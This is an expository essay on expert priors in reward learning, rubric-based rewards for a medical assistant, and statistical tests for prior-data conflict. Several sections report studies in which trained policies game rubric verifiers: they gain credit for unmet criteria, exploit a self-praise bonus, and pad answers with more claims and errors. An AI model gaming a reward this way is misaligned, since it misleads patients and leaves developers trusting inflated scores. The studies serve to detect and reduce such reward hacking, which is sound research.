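Suppose each available pair differs by one unit on a single feature. The physicians' standard deviation is 0.1 for brevity and 1 for both correctness and completeness. A choice between two similar answers is about as informative as a measurement with σ² = 4. The first question about completeness then has an expected gain of 0.11, compared with 0.001 for a question about brevity, about 90 times less. The algorithm would select nearly 400 questions each about correctness and completeness before its first about brevity.

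Surprising answers wouldn't change this order. In the linear model, each observation updates the covariance by

S_new⁻¹ = S_old⁻¹ + φφᵀ / σ².

The formula includes the question but not the answer, so, as Sloman and colleagues point out, an experimenter could work out the whole sequence of questions before collecting any data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers somewhat affect which questions come later, but a feature with a very narrow prior still offers little expected gain.

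With an unlimited budget, the algorithm would eventually test brevity and correct the weight, but real projects stop sooner. If the developers stopped once no question had an expected gain above 0.005, they would finish after about 190 pairs without testing brevity. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) notes the same problem in economics, where people can sensibly keep a wrong belief because testing it costs more than they expect to gain.

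Choosing questions adaptively can also make a wrong model worse. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains that such methods rely on the model twice, first to choose the questions and then to interpret the answers. Sloman and colleagues measured the effect in 1,000 simulated experiments, comparing adaptive with random sampling under different assumed models. The true relationship was a curve. When the assumed model was a straight line, adaptive sampling led to worse predictions than random sampling. Judging by the formula, this is probably because extreme values are the most informative about a line's slope, so the algorithm would gain little by sampling the middle, where the curve would show.

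A similar mistake could occur with medical answers. Patients might prefer 150 words to either 20 or 600. A model that assigns a constant value to each extra word would mostly compare very short answers with very long ones. If patients disliked both equally, the model would estimate that length has no effect on their preferences.

Sloman and colleagues also simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles. They used a model in which people maximise expected utility, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Adaptive questions again led to worse predictions than random ones, and the harm generally grew with the model's error.

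Choosing questions adaptively did no harm when the model could represent the truth. In the curve experiments, models that allowed for a curve learned faster from adaptive questions than from random ones and ended up equally accurate. The same happened with gambles when the simulated people maximised expected utility. In the curve experiments, the harm also disappeared with a wrong model if that model assumed much noisier observations. When Sloman and colleagues kept the old questions and changed only the assumed noise, the improvement was almost the same, so the benefit came mainly from less confident predictions rather than better questions. However, a model that assumes more noise learns less from each answer.

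A learner that chooses its own data may never settle on an answer, even a wrong one. Kleijn and van der Vaart assume independent observations from a fixed distribution, but that assumption fails when current beliefs determine the next question. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes earlier work in which a monopolist cycles forever when its model of demand is wrong. It also cites a case in which an overconfident agent's actions produce data that reinforce its wrong beliefs.

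The simplest remedy is to choose some comparisons without using the model. If the medical assistant's developers picked 100 of their 1,000 pairs at random, with each feature equally likely, about 33 would test brevity. Pairs from real conversations would be better, since they can differ in ways that nobody listed. Sloman and colleagues also recommend exploratory questions of this kind.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, build this protection into the selection rule. They split a model's prediction error into three parts:

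error = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

Here f* is the truth, f̄ is the best prediction the model could make, and f̂ is the prediction after training. The first part comes from the model's form, so no data can reduce it. The second comes from imperfect training. The third is positive when the two errors point in the same direction and negative when they offset each other. Tang and colleagues' rule selects questions that are informative, resemble the cases the model will be used on, and are likely to make the errors offset each other. In their experiments, it did better than rules based only on informativeness, only on resemblance, or on both. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead proposes planning for the worst case, much as Lazzati and Metelli do when choosing among rewards.

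### Labels that share the prior's source

Random pairs don't help if the people who label them have the same blind spot as the experts. Suppose the developers hire raters and train them with guidelines that the physicians wrote. The guidelines mention correctness and completeness but not length, so the raters ignore length and split evenly on pairs that differ only in brevity. After 10,000 such labels, the estimated brevity weight would be 0, give or take 0.02. The developers might take this as strong confirmation of the physicians' prior, but the raters were following the physicians' own guidelines.

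Adding some patients to the pool helps only a little. If trained raters supply four labels in five and patients supply the rest, shorter answers win about 55% of the time, and the fitted weight settles near 0.19 however many labels the team collects in those proportions. Bayesian updating works correctly here, but it learns the pool's preferences, which differ from the ones the developers wanted it to learn.

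*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily training and interfaces can change people's choices. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring system, then steered one group towards judging a route by the points it collected and another by how close its decisions came to the best possible ones.

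| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards points | Shift towards decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each route | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small | Too small to rule out chance |

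In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The effects of wording were hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one way of judging caused a significant shift towards another.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. When people don't choose by the rule an algorithm assumes, the learned reward suffers, and researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead help people follow the assumed rule, which may also be simpler or need less data. They want to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. In most of their experiments, rewards learned from the resulting choices led to near-optimal behaviour more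 often. The main exception was training people to count points. People followed the rule more closely, but the learned reward got worse, which the researchers attribute to a problem with identifiability.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check their results because they had set the scoring system themselves. Nobody has set the true reward for medical answers, so developers can't tell from the labels alone whether their guidelines have made raters clearer about what they value or changed what they count as valuable. Guidelines that list the relevant features also go further than the experiments did, by telling raters what should matter. Raters may even override their own judgement without such guidelines. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes did so when they believed their answers would shape a learning system.

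Developers can measure the influence of guidelines by randomly assigning raters to judge the same pairs with or without guidelines. If raters without guidelines chose the shorter answer 73% of the time and those with guidelines 50%, about 100 labels from each group would be enough to detect the difference. The group without guidelines should consist of patients, since physicians might ignore length even without instructions. Because no wording of the question is neutral, it is also worth asking some patients which answer they prefer and others which one they would rather receive from their own doctor.

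## Expert-written rubrics as rewards

Raters who have read the physicians' guidelines can still choose the shorter answer if they strongly prefer it. Many developers now skip the raters and turn the guidelines into the reward. Experts write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a language model called the verifier decides whether an answer meets each one. The developers then train the policy to score well on the rubric.

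### From criteria to a score

The reward for an answer is a normalised sum:

R = Σₖ wₖgₖ / (sum of the positive weights).

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe flaws have negative weights. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights makes the best possible score 1, however many criteria there are.

Suppose a patient asks the medical assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the physicians have written five criteria for this question (the weights and answers are invented):

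| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor first | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs of kidney problems | 2 | No | Yes |
| Tells the patient to stop the blood pressure tablets | −6 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **12/14 = 0.86** | **14/14 = 1.00** |

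The long answer has 300 extra words and wrongly claims that taking ibuprofen with food protects the kidneys. The rubric has no criterion for either fault, so the answer still gets full marks. If it is one unit more complete and three units longer than the shorter answer, and patients give completeness a weight of 1.5 and brevity a weight of 1, only 18% of patients would choose it, even before counting the false claim.

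Developers often train on these scores with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Criteria that every answer in the group meets, or that none meets, have no effect. If the answers differ only in whether they list the warning signs, those that list them get the same advantage whether that criterion is worth 2 points or 5. A minor criterion can therefore have a large influence once the policy reliably meets the major ones.

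Some developers also give credit for each flaw an answer avoids. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does this and divides the total credit by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which would give the short answer (12 + 6) / 20 = 0.90. For any one question, this only shifts and rescales the scores, so the advantages stay the same.

### Why a rubric is such a strong prior

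The physicians' narrow range for brevity counted as much as about 400 comparisons. No number of comparisons can override a rubric, because ordinary rubric training updates the policy but not the criteria or the weights the experts gave them. Even if 10,000 patients chose the short answer, its reward would still be 0.86. A criterion the experts left out keeps a weight of zero, like any feature excluded from a reward formula.

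Longer training can also make an omission from the rubric more harmful, because each step gives the policy another chance to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

### What rubrics offer

Physicians can read a rubric, argue about it and change a line, which they can't do with the parameters of a neural network. A rubric can also capture requirements specific to one question, such as mentioning a drug interaction, that a general preference for "completeness" would miss.

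In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Language models wrote a separate rubric for each question using a reference answer. Compared with training on a verifier's direct rating from 1 to 10, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

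In the best method, the verifier read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the normalised sum, so it could take other qualities into account. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums offered more control but could be brittle.

In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
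|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer raised the score for machine-written rubrics by about four points, enough to match the human-written ones. This suggests that physicians could save time by writing good answers and letting a model turn them into criteria. But this method also turns any mistake in a reference answer into a criterion. One rubric in the medical dataset gives 5 of its 22 positive points for recommending about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. If that dose were wrong, training would teach the policy to recommend it.

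Gunjal and colleagues also tried scoring every answer against the same generic criteria, such as whether it was concise and contained correct information. This did worse than using rubrics written for each question, because the generic criteria missed what mattered in each case. So developers can't fix the physicians' blind spot just by switching to a general checklist.

The HealthBench gain may overstate the improvement, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics. A model trained to meet listed criteria should do well on such a test, even if it gets worse in ways that neither set of rubrics covers. The multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but the gain on them was much smaller.

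### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. A typical summary had 12 criteria. Of all the criteria used, about 70% described content to include and 30% described content to avoid.

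The physician judgements that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed come from HealthBench. Agreement between physicians on the consensus criteria ranged from 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1, acting as verifier, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which is substantial given that they judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two people who voted "met" that often at random would split on only 35% of cases. Splits were most common on criteria about asking the patient for more information (30%) and least common on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19%).

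Many of these criteria also express values. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the requirements in the consensus criteria into normative, factual and procedural. By majority vote, the models classed 70% as normative, although they often disagreed. Patients might have written different criteria, for example about how much reassurance or detail to give.

### When the verifier is wrong

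A policy can get a high rubric score without giving better answers. The verifier may give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave something out, so that an answer meets every criterion and is still poor. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

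To measure verifier error, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria each verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed at 15–21% for medicine and 19–28% for science. The weak verifier's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. HealthBench scores showed a similar pattern. With the weak verifier they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277, while with the strong one they reached 0.319 and barely fell.

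The verifiers made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. As an example of the first kind, a verifier might mark "suggests paracetamol and explains why" as met when the answer suggests paracetamol but doesn't explain why. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in similar proportions.

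In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a rubric criterion, deleted the content the criterion required, and had verifiers grade the edited answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 70%.

There is also direct evidence that a policy will learn to exploit a verifier's bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the rubric scores of responses with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score, excluding the bonus, stalled or fell. Training on HealthBench raised a small model's test score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

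Developers can look for verifier error without paying for a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, though the verifier's scores were still rising. But the check only measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't detect that the rubric is incomplete.

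### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect verifier can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such omissions by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model. A panel of three judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

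They also rated the answers on several qualities from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench's conversations:

| Quality | Medical questions, before and after training | HealthBench, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
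| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the medical questions, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The trained model covered more, but it made more mistakes and buried the useful parts, the same faults as in the long ibuprofen answer.

A stronger verifier reduced the damage without removing it. On medical questions, one judge's rating of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons when the judge didn't see the rubric.

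Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the balance of the criteria. In the rubrics for the medical questions, things to include carried 90.2% of the weight and things to avoid only 8.6%. In HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

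This imbalance is understandable because a physician can list the five facts that an answer about ibuprofen needs, but not every false statement it might contain. Criteria for having the verifier check for errors in general carried only 3.6% of the weight. A policy that adds ten more claims may therefore gain credit for those on the list and lose little for those that are wrong.

### How far to trust these results

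The judges in these comparisons were language models, and they might share errors with the verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on other medical and science answers, and its members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement. This supports their judgements on individual criteria, but not necessarily their overall preferences between answers.

The judges without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may also have increased the gap. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's style. A comparison by patients would be more convincing, especially on length.

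Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences between runs could be due to chance. The evidence that unbalanced criteria caused the decline is correlational. For a given question, answers that met more "include" criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy with more weight on things to avoid, which would have tested the explanation directly.

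The main rubrics were machine-generated too, so physicians might have written better ones. HealthBench offers some support for this, since its rubrics were more balanced and agreed more often with the judges who had no rubric. But in both comparisons the policy had been trained on the machine-written rubrics, so the results don't show what training on HealthBench's criteria would do.

Physician-written rubrics can miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single clinical errors into otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the same rubric. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the scores often didn't change. Twelve reviewers with clinical training examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

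Rubrics detected errors better when they included the facts to check, but experts can write such criteria only for mistakes they expect. On a separate set of medical questions, removing the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39% on the hardest errors.

### Adding criteria during training

Several research groups have tried to repair rubrics by revising them as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with human-written criteria. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to each question. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other comes from either the previous step's policy or the original model. The language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into new weighted criteria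 and removes duplicates.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error caused by missing criteria. If g_true is the direction in which the complete rubric would push the policy, and g_used is the direction in which the current one does, then

‖g_true − g_used‖ ≤ C × Σ|w_missing|.

The constant C depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The bound follows because each missing criterion can change an answer's reward by at most its weight. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight therefore lowers the largest possible error, but adding an irrelevant one doesn't.

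They tested the method on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system:

| Rewards used in training | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written rubrics plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
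| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria, compared with previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria, compared with original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |

The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone, but by only two to four points after adjusting for answer length. Training on human-written rubrics added 16 points to the ordinary win rate and nothing to the length-adjusted one, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

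This method can add considerations that the original experts missed. For example, some of the new criteria penalised answers for listing too much. But the new criteria come from a language model, not from patients. If one ibuprofen answer is 300 words longer than another, the model might write a criterion that rewards the extra detail. Comparing the policy with the original model should at least make such differences easier to see, because the original model's answers have not grown longer during training.

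*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) draws on a wider range of sources. Its system answers research questions by searching the web, and a language model writes the initial rubric for each question from search results. During training, the language model compares the policy's answers and adds criteria for new strengths and for recurring faults, such as copying sources word for word. It drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those that separate the answers most.

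Models trained with these evolving rubrics scored up to two points higher than models trained with the initial rubrics alone, averaged over three benchmarks including HealthBench, and the gap widened during training. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, criteria based on search results led to an average score of 56.7 across four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for criteria written from the model's own knowledge.

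A search can bring in views from outside the expert panel, such as a patient group's advice on painkillers, but few pages about ibuprofen discuss how long an answer should be. The rule for dropping criteria is another obstacle. If the policy has learned to write only long answers, they all fail a criterion such as "uses fewer than 150 words", so the system drops that criterion when it is most needed. Developers could avoid this by protecting some criteria from removal and including short answers in the comparisons.

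Fan and Yoon's method revises the rubric more cautiously. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails and rewrites vague ones, but each revision must preserve the original meaning. It also gives credit only for content the answer contains and can support. The method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with a fixed verifier. It defends well against verifier error, but preserving the experts' meaning also preserves their omissions. A separate check for relevance, coherence and concision can cut an answer's reward by up to half, and it applies the developers' view of padding regardless of what the experts wrote.

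### Adding criteria for what to avoid

Adding negative criteria could correct rubrics that put too little weight on faults, but the results so far are mixed. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without machine-written "pitfall" criteria. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics was poor at predicting which mistakes mattered. Farrow and colleagues found that criteria aimed at a known type of error caught more of those errors, but also flagged some of the original answers.

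Negative criteria may work better when they are written after seeing what the policy does wrong. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, have a language model do this at every training step for a system that answers questions about recordings. They also add a reward of 1 − length/L, where L is a reference length, because satisfying more criteria tends to produce longer reasoning. The trained system beat many comparable models on three benchmarks, and its reasoning settled at a stable length. Because training combined the negative criteria with the length reward and a reward for correct answers, the result doesn't show how much the negative criteria contributed.

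For the medical assistant, a word count would probably be a safer check on length than asking a verifier whether an answer is too long. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked Gemini-3-Flash to classify the length of 100 synthetic chatbot answers. It identified 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long.

Negative criteria add outside views only if outsiders help write them. Physicians who left out brevity are unlikely to add "longer than the patient needs", and if a language model writes the criteria after reviewing the policy's mistakes, they will reflect that model's standard for what counts as a mistake. A length penalty corrects the omission, but someone has to set its strength. Developers could base it on patients' choices between short and long answers.

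### Letting patients set the weights

People's choices can inform the other weights in a rubric too. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a method that starts with every set of weights that adds up to one and gives each criterion at least 1%. Each time a person chooses between two answers, the method rules out the weights that would have ranked the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one. The study used up to eight early choices from each of 80 people, then checked the remaining weights against later records. It concludes that developers still need to check separately how often the resulting rankings are wrong.

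Suppose the physicians add a brevity criterion to the ibuprofen rubric, and only the short answer meets it. If a patient then picks the short answer, that choice rules out any weights that count listing the warning signs at least as much as brevity. Without the brevity criterion, the long answer meets every criterion the short one does and also lists the warning signs, so no permitted weights can explain the patient's choice. The method can't identify the missing criterion, but if many patients make the same choice, the developers have good reason to ask them why.

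## Testing for entrenched bias and repairing the prior

Asking patients why they chose an answer can uncover a missing criterion, but it takes time. Developers can run two faster tests using only data they already have. One is to refit the reward under different priors, and the other is to calculate how surprising the patients' choices would be if the physicians were right.

Suppose patients have compared 200 pairs of answers that differ by one unit of brevity, and chose the shorter answer in 146 of them. These choices alone put the brevity weight at 1, with a standard error of 0.16. Combined with the physicians' prior of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they give only 0.28. (This treats the evidence from the choices as a normal distribution, as do the later figures. The exact Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.31.)

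### Refitting under other priors

The developers can refit the reward three times, with the prior weakened, then removed, then reversed, and see which conclusions change. With a linear reward this takes seconds. Suppose they want to know whether training will encourage padding that makes an answer one unit more complete but two units longer. A second set of 200 pairs, which vary only in completeness, implies a completeness weight of 1.5. The physicians' prior for that weight was 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

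| Prior | Brevity weight | Completeness weight | Change in reward from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.28 | 1.44 | +0.88 |
| 3.5 times wider | 0.83 | 1.49 | −0.16 |
| Removed | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Reversed | 0.28 | 1.20 | +0.64 |
| A critic's guesses (brevity 1, completeness 0) | 1.00 | 1.32 | −0.68 |

Reversing a prior flips the sign of its best guess, which has no effect when the guess is zero, so the last row uses an imagined critic's guesses with the physicians' standard deviations. The completeness weight is well above zero in every row, so its positive sign comes from the patients. The reward for padding disappears when the physicians' prior is weakened, so it comes from the physicians.

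Viele's *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* describes a "tipping point" analysis, which finds how much influence a prior needs for a result to hold. Here, padding is no longer rewarded once the standard deviation for brevity exceeds about 0.26, which is 2.6 times the physicians' stated value. The aircraft panel's ranges were about 3.5 times too narrow, so ordinary overconfidence would be enough to overturn the result.

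It helps to write down the conclusion being tested before running the refits. In an invented cancer trial, Penn varied the prior over a grid. The estimated response rate ranged from 33% to 52%, and the probability that the true rate exceeded the 30% target ranged from 71% to 100%. Penn calls the conclusion stable because the estimate never fell below 30%. But under a rule requiring a probability of at least 97.5%, the drug would have passed with some of these priors and failed with others.

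The test must be adapted for other forms of expert judgement. If the physicians supplied a fixed reward, the developers can halve it, set it to zero or multiply it by −1, and retrain the correction each time. If the physicians labelled pairs, the developers can leave those labels out. With a rubric, they can rescore stored answers under different weights, but this won't show how a policy trained on those weights would behave.

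### Measuring the conflict

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, connect this kind of sensitivity to prior-data conflict, which occurs when the data would be very unlikely if the prior were right. The class of inferences they study is robust to the choice of prior when there is no conflict, but may not be otherwise.

The usual measure is a p-value that the statistician George Box proposed in 1980. If the prior has mean μ and standard deviation s, and the data alone give an estimate ŵ with standard error e, then

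z = (ŵ − μ) / √(s² + e²),

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(|z|)),

surprise = −log₂ p.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The denominator of z accounts for both the physicians' uncertainty and the chance variation in the patients' choices. For the physicians' prior on brevity, z is 1 / √(0.1² + 0.16²), or about 5.3, so p is about one in ten million. The surprise is 23 bits, the same as for a fair coin landing heads 23 times in a row. The prior implies that about 100 of the 200 patients, give or take 17, would choose the shorter answer, but 146 did.

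Penn's software flags a conflict when p falls below 0.05. With fifty features, this would produce two or three false alarms even if every prior were good. A threshold of 7 bits, or p below 0.008, would produce about one false alarm per 130 features. The software also reports several other measures, but as Penn points out, they all depend on the same distance between prior and data, so their agreement adds no evidence. Penn has not yet measured how often they raise false alarms in repeated use.

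A test may find no bias because it has too little data. With 20 pairs, at least 15 patients would have to choose the shorter answer for p to fall below 0.05, so the test would miss the physicians' mistake about half the time.

Before blaming the prior, the developers should check the choice model. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) point out in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* that no prior can make up for a poor model. If patients like answers of medium length best, no single brevity weight will fit their choices. With a weight of 1, the shorter answer should win about 73% of the time when it is one unit shorter and about 88% when it is two units shorter, which the developers can easily check against patients' choices.

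Nott and colleagues also provide a way to test for a particular kind of mistake. They add an adjustable number t to the prior, where t = 0 gives the original, and calculate

S = d/dt ln p(D | t) at t = 0.

S measures how quickly the data become more probable as the prior changes in the chosen direction. To judge whether S is unusually large, the developers compare it with values from data simulated under the original prior. If t widens all the physicians' ranges together, the test is for overconfidence. If t shifts all their best guesses about presentation in the same direction, the test is for a shared bias, which could be too small to notice in any one weight.

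A conflict doesn't show whether the prior or the data is wrong. The physicians may have said what patients ought to want, or the 200 patients may all have come from one unusually rushed clinic. Nott and colleagues argue that the response should depend on the cause. In their example, a prior was built on an earlier experiment whose data turn out to have been misreported. Replacing that prior is clearly legitimate, even though the new data prompted the investigation. They also recommend investigating conflicts even when there is enough data to outweigh the prior, because a conflict can reveal a flaw in the elicitation. If the physicians misread the question about brevity, they may have misread others for which the developers have fewer comparisons.

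### A prior that can give way

The developers can avoid rewriting the prior after seeing a conflict by choosing one in advance that loses influence when it is wrong. A robust mixture prior combines the experts' distribution with a much wider one:

f(w) = 0.8 × N(0, 0.1²) + 0.2 × N(0, 1²).

N(m, s²) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The 80% is the initial probability that the physicians' range can be trusted. Data change this probability according to how well each part predicted them:

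new share = 0.8 × m₁ / (0.8 × m₁ + 0.2 × m₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the probability densities of the observed estimate under the two parts. For an estimate of 1 they are about 0.0000017 and 0.24, so the physicians' share falls from 80% to about 0.003%. The brevity weight becomes 0.98 instead of 0.28.

*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a small trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials suggested that about a quarter of patients on placebo would improve. In the example, the prior based on those trials has a weight of 75%, and a uniform distribution has the remaining 25%. If four of the new trial's six placebo patients had improved, the weight on the earlier trials would have fallen to 47.5%. The estimated improvement rate would have been 47%, with a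 95% range of 20–87%, compared with 31% and a range of 19–44% without the uniform distribution. The wider range is reasonable given only six patients.

### Choosing the mixture

Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that, for a single weight, putting a probability distribution on the share gives the same result as using the distribution's average, so developers who worry about committing to exactly 80% gain nothing by adding one. The researchers suggest choosing a share of 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 10%.

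With 200 pairs, every share on that list gives a brevity weight of about 0.98. With only 20 pairs implying the same weight, a share of 90% gives about 0.18 and a share of 50% gives about 0.55, so the choice of share matters most when data are scarce. The panel's answers to the seed questions are a reasonable guide to that choice. If about one in five answers missed by far more than the experts' ranges allowed, the wide part should get about 20%.

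The wide part can also be too wide. Suppose the 200 choices had implied a weight of 0.6. With a standard deviation of 1 for the wide part, the mixture gives 0.55. With a standard deviation of 100, it gives only 0.23, because a distribution spread so widely assigns little probability to any particular value, including the right one. Drug trials commonly use a distribution that carries as much information as one patient in each arm. For the brevity weight, the equivalent is one pair, or a standard deviation of about 2.

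The mixture has little downside when the experts are right. The table compares it with other priors, including the power prior explained below, after 200 pairs.

| Prior | Typical error if the true weight is 0 | Estimate if choices imply 0.4 | Estimate if choices imply 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 80/20 mixture | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Power prior with γ = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
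| None | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The mixture works least well when the physicians are moderately wrong. If 60% of patients choose the shorter answer, which implies a weight of 0.4, the mixture still assigns about 65% of the probability to the physicians' prior, and the estimate moves only about halfway to 0.4. The developers would need more pairs to tell whether the physicians were wrong or the difference was due to chance.

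### Power priors and tempered updating

A power prior weakens the experts' judgement by a fixed amount. In drug trials, analysts raise the likelihood of earlier data to a power γ between 0 and 1. Developers can do the same to an expert's distribution, which for a normal prior changes the variance from s² to s²/γ. With γ = 0.1, the physicians' prior counts as much as 40 pairs instead of 400. Everyone can see in advance how much the prior will count, and Viele notes that the FDA's medical device centre often prefers such fixed discounts. But the developers lose 90% of the prior's value even when the physicians are right.

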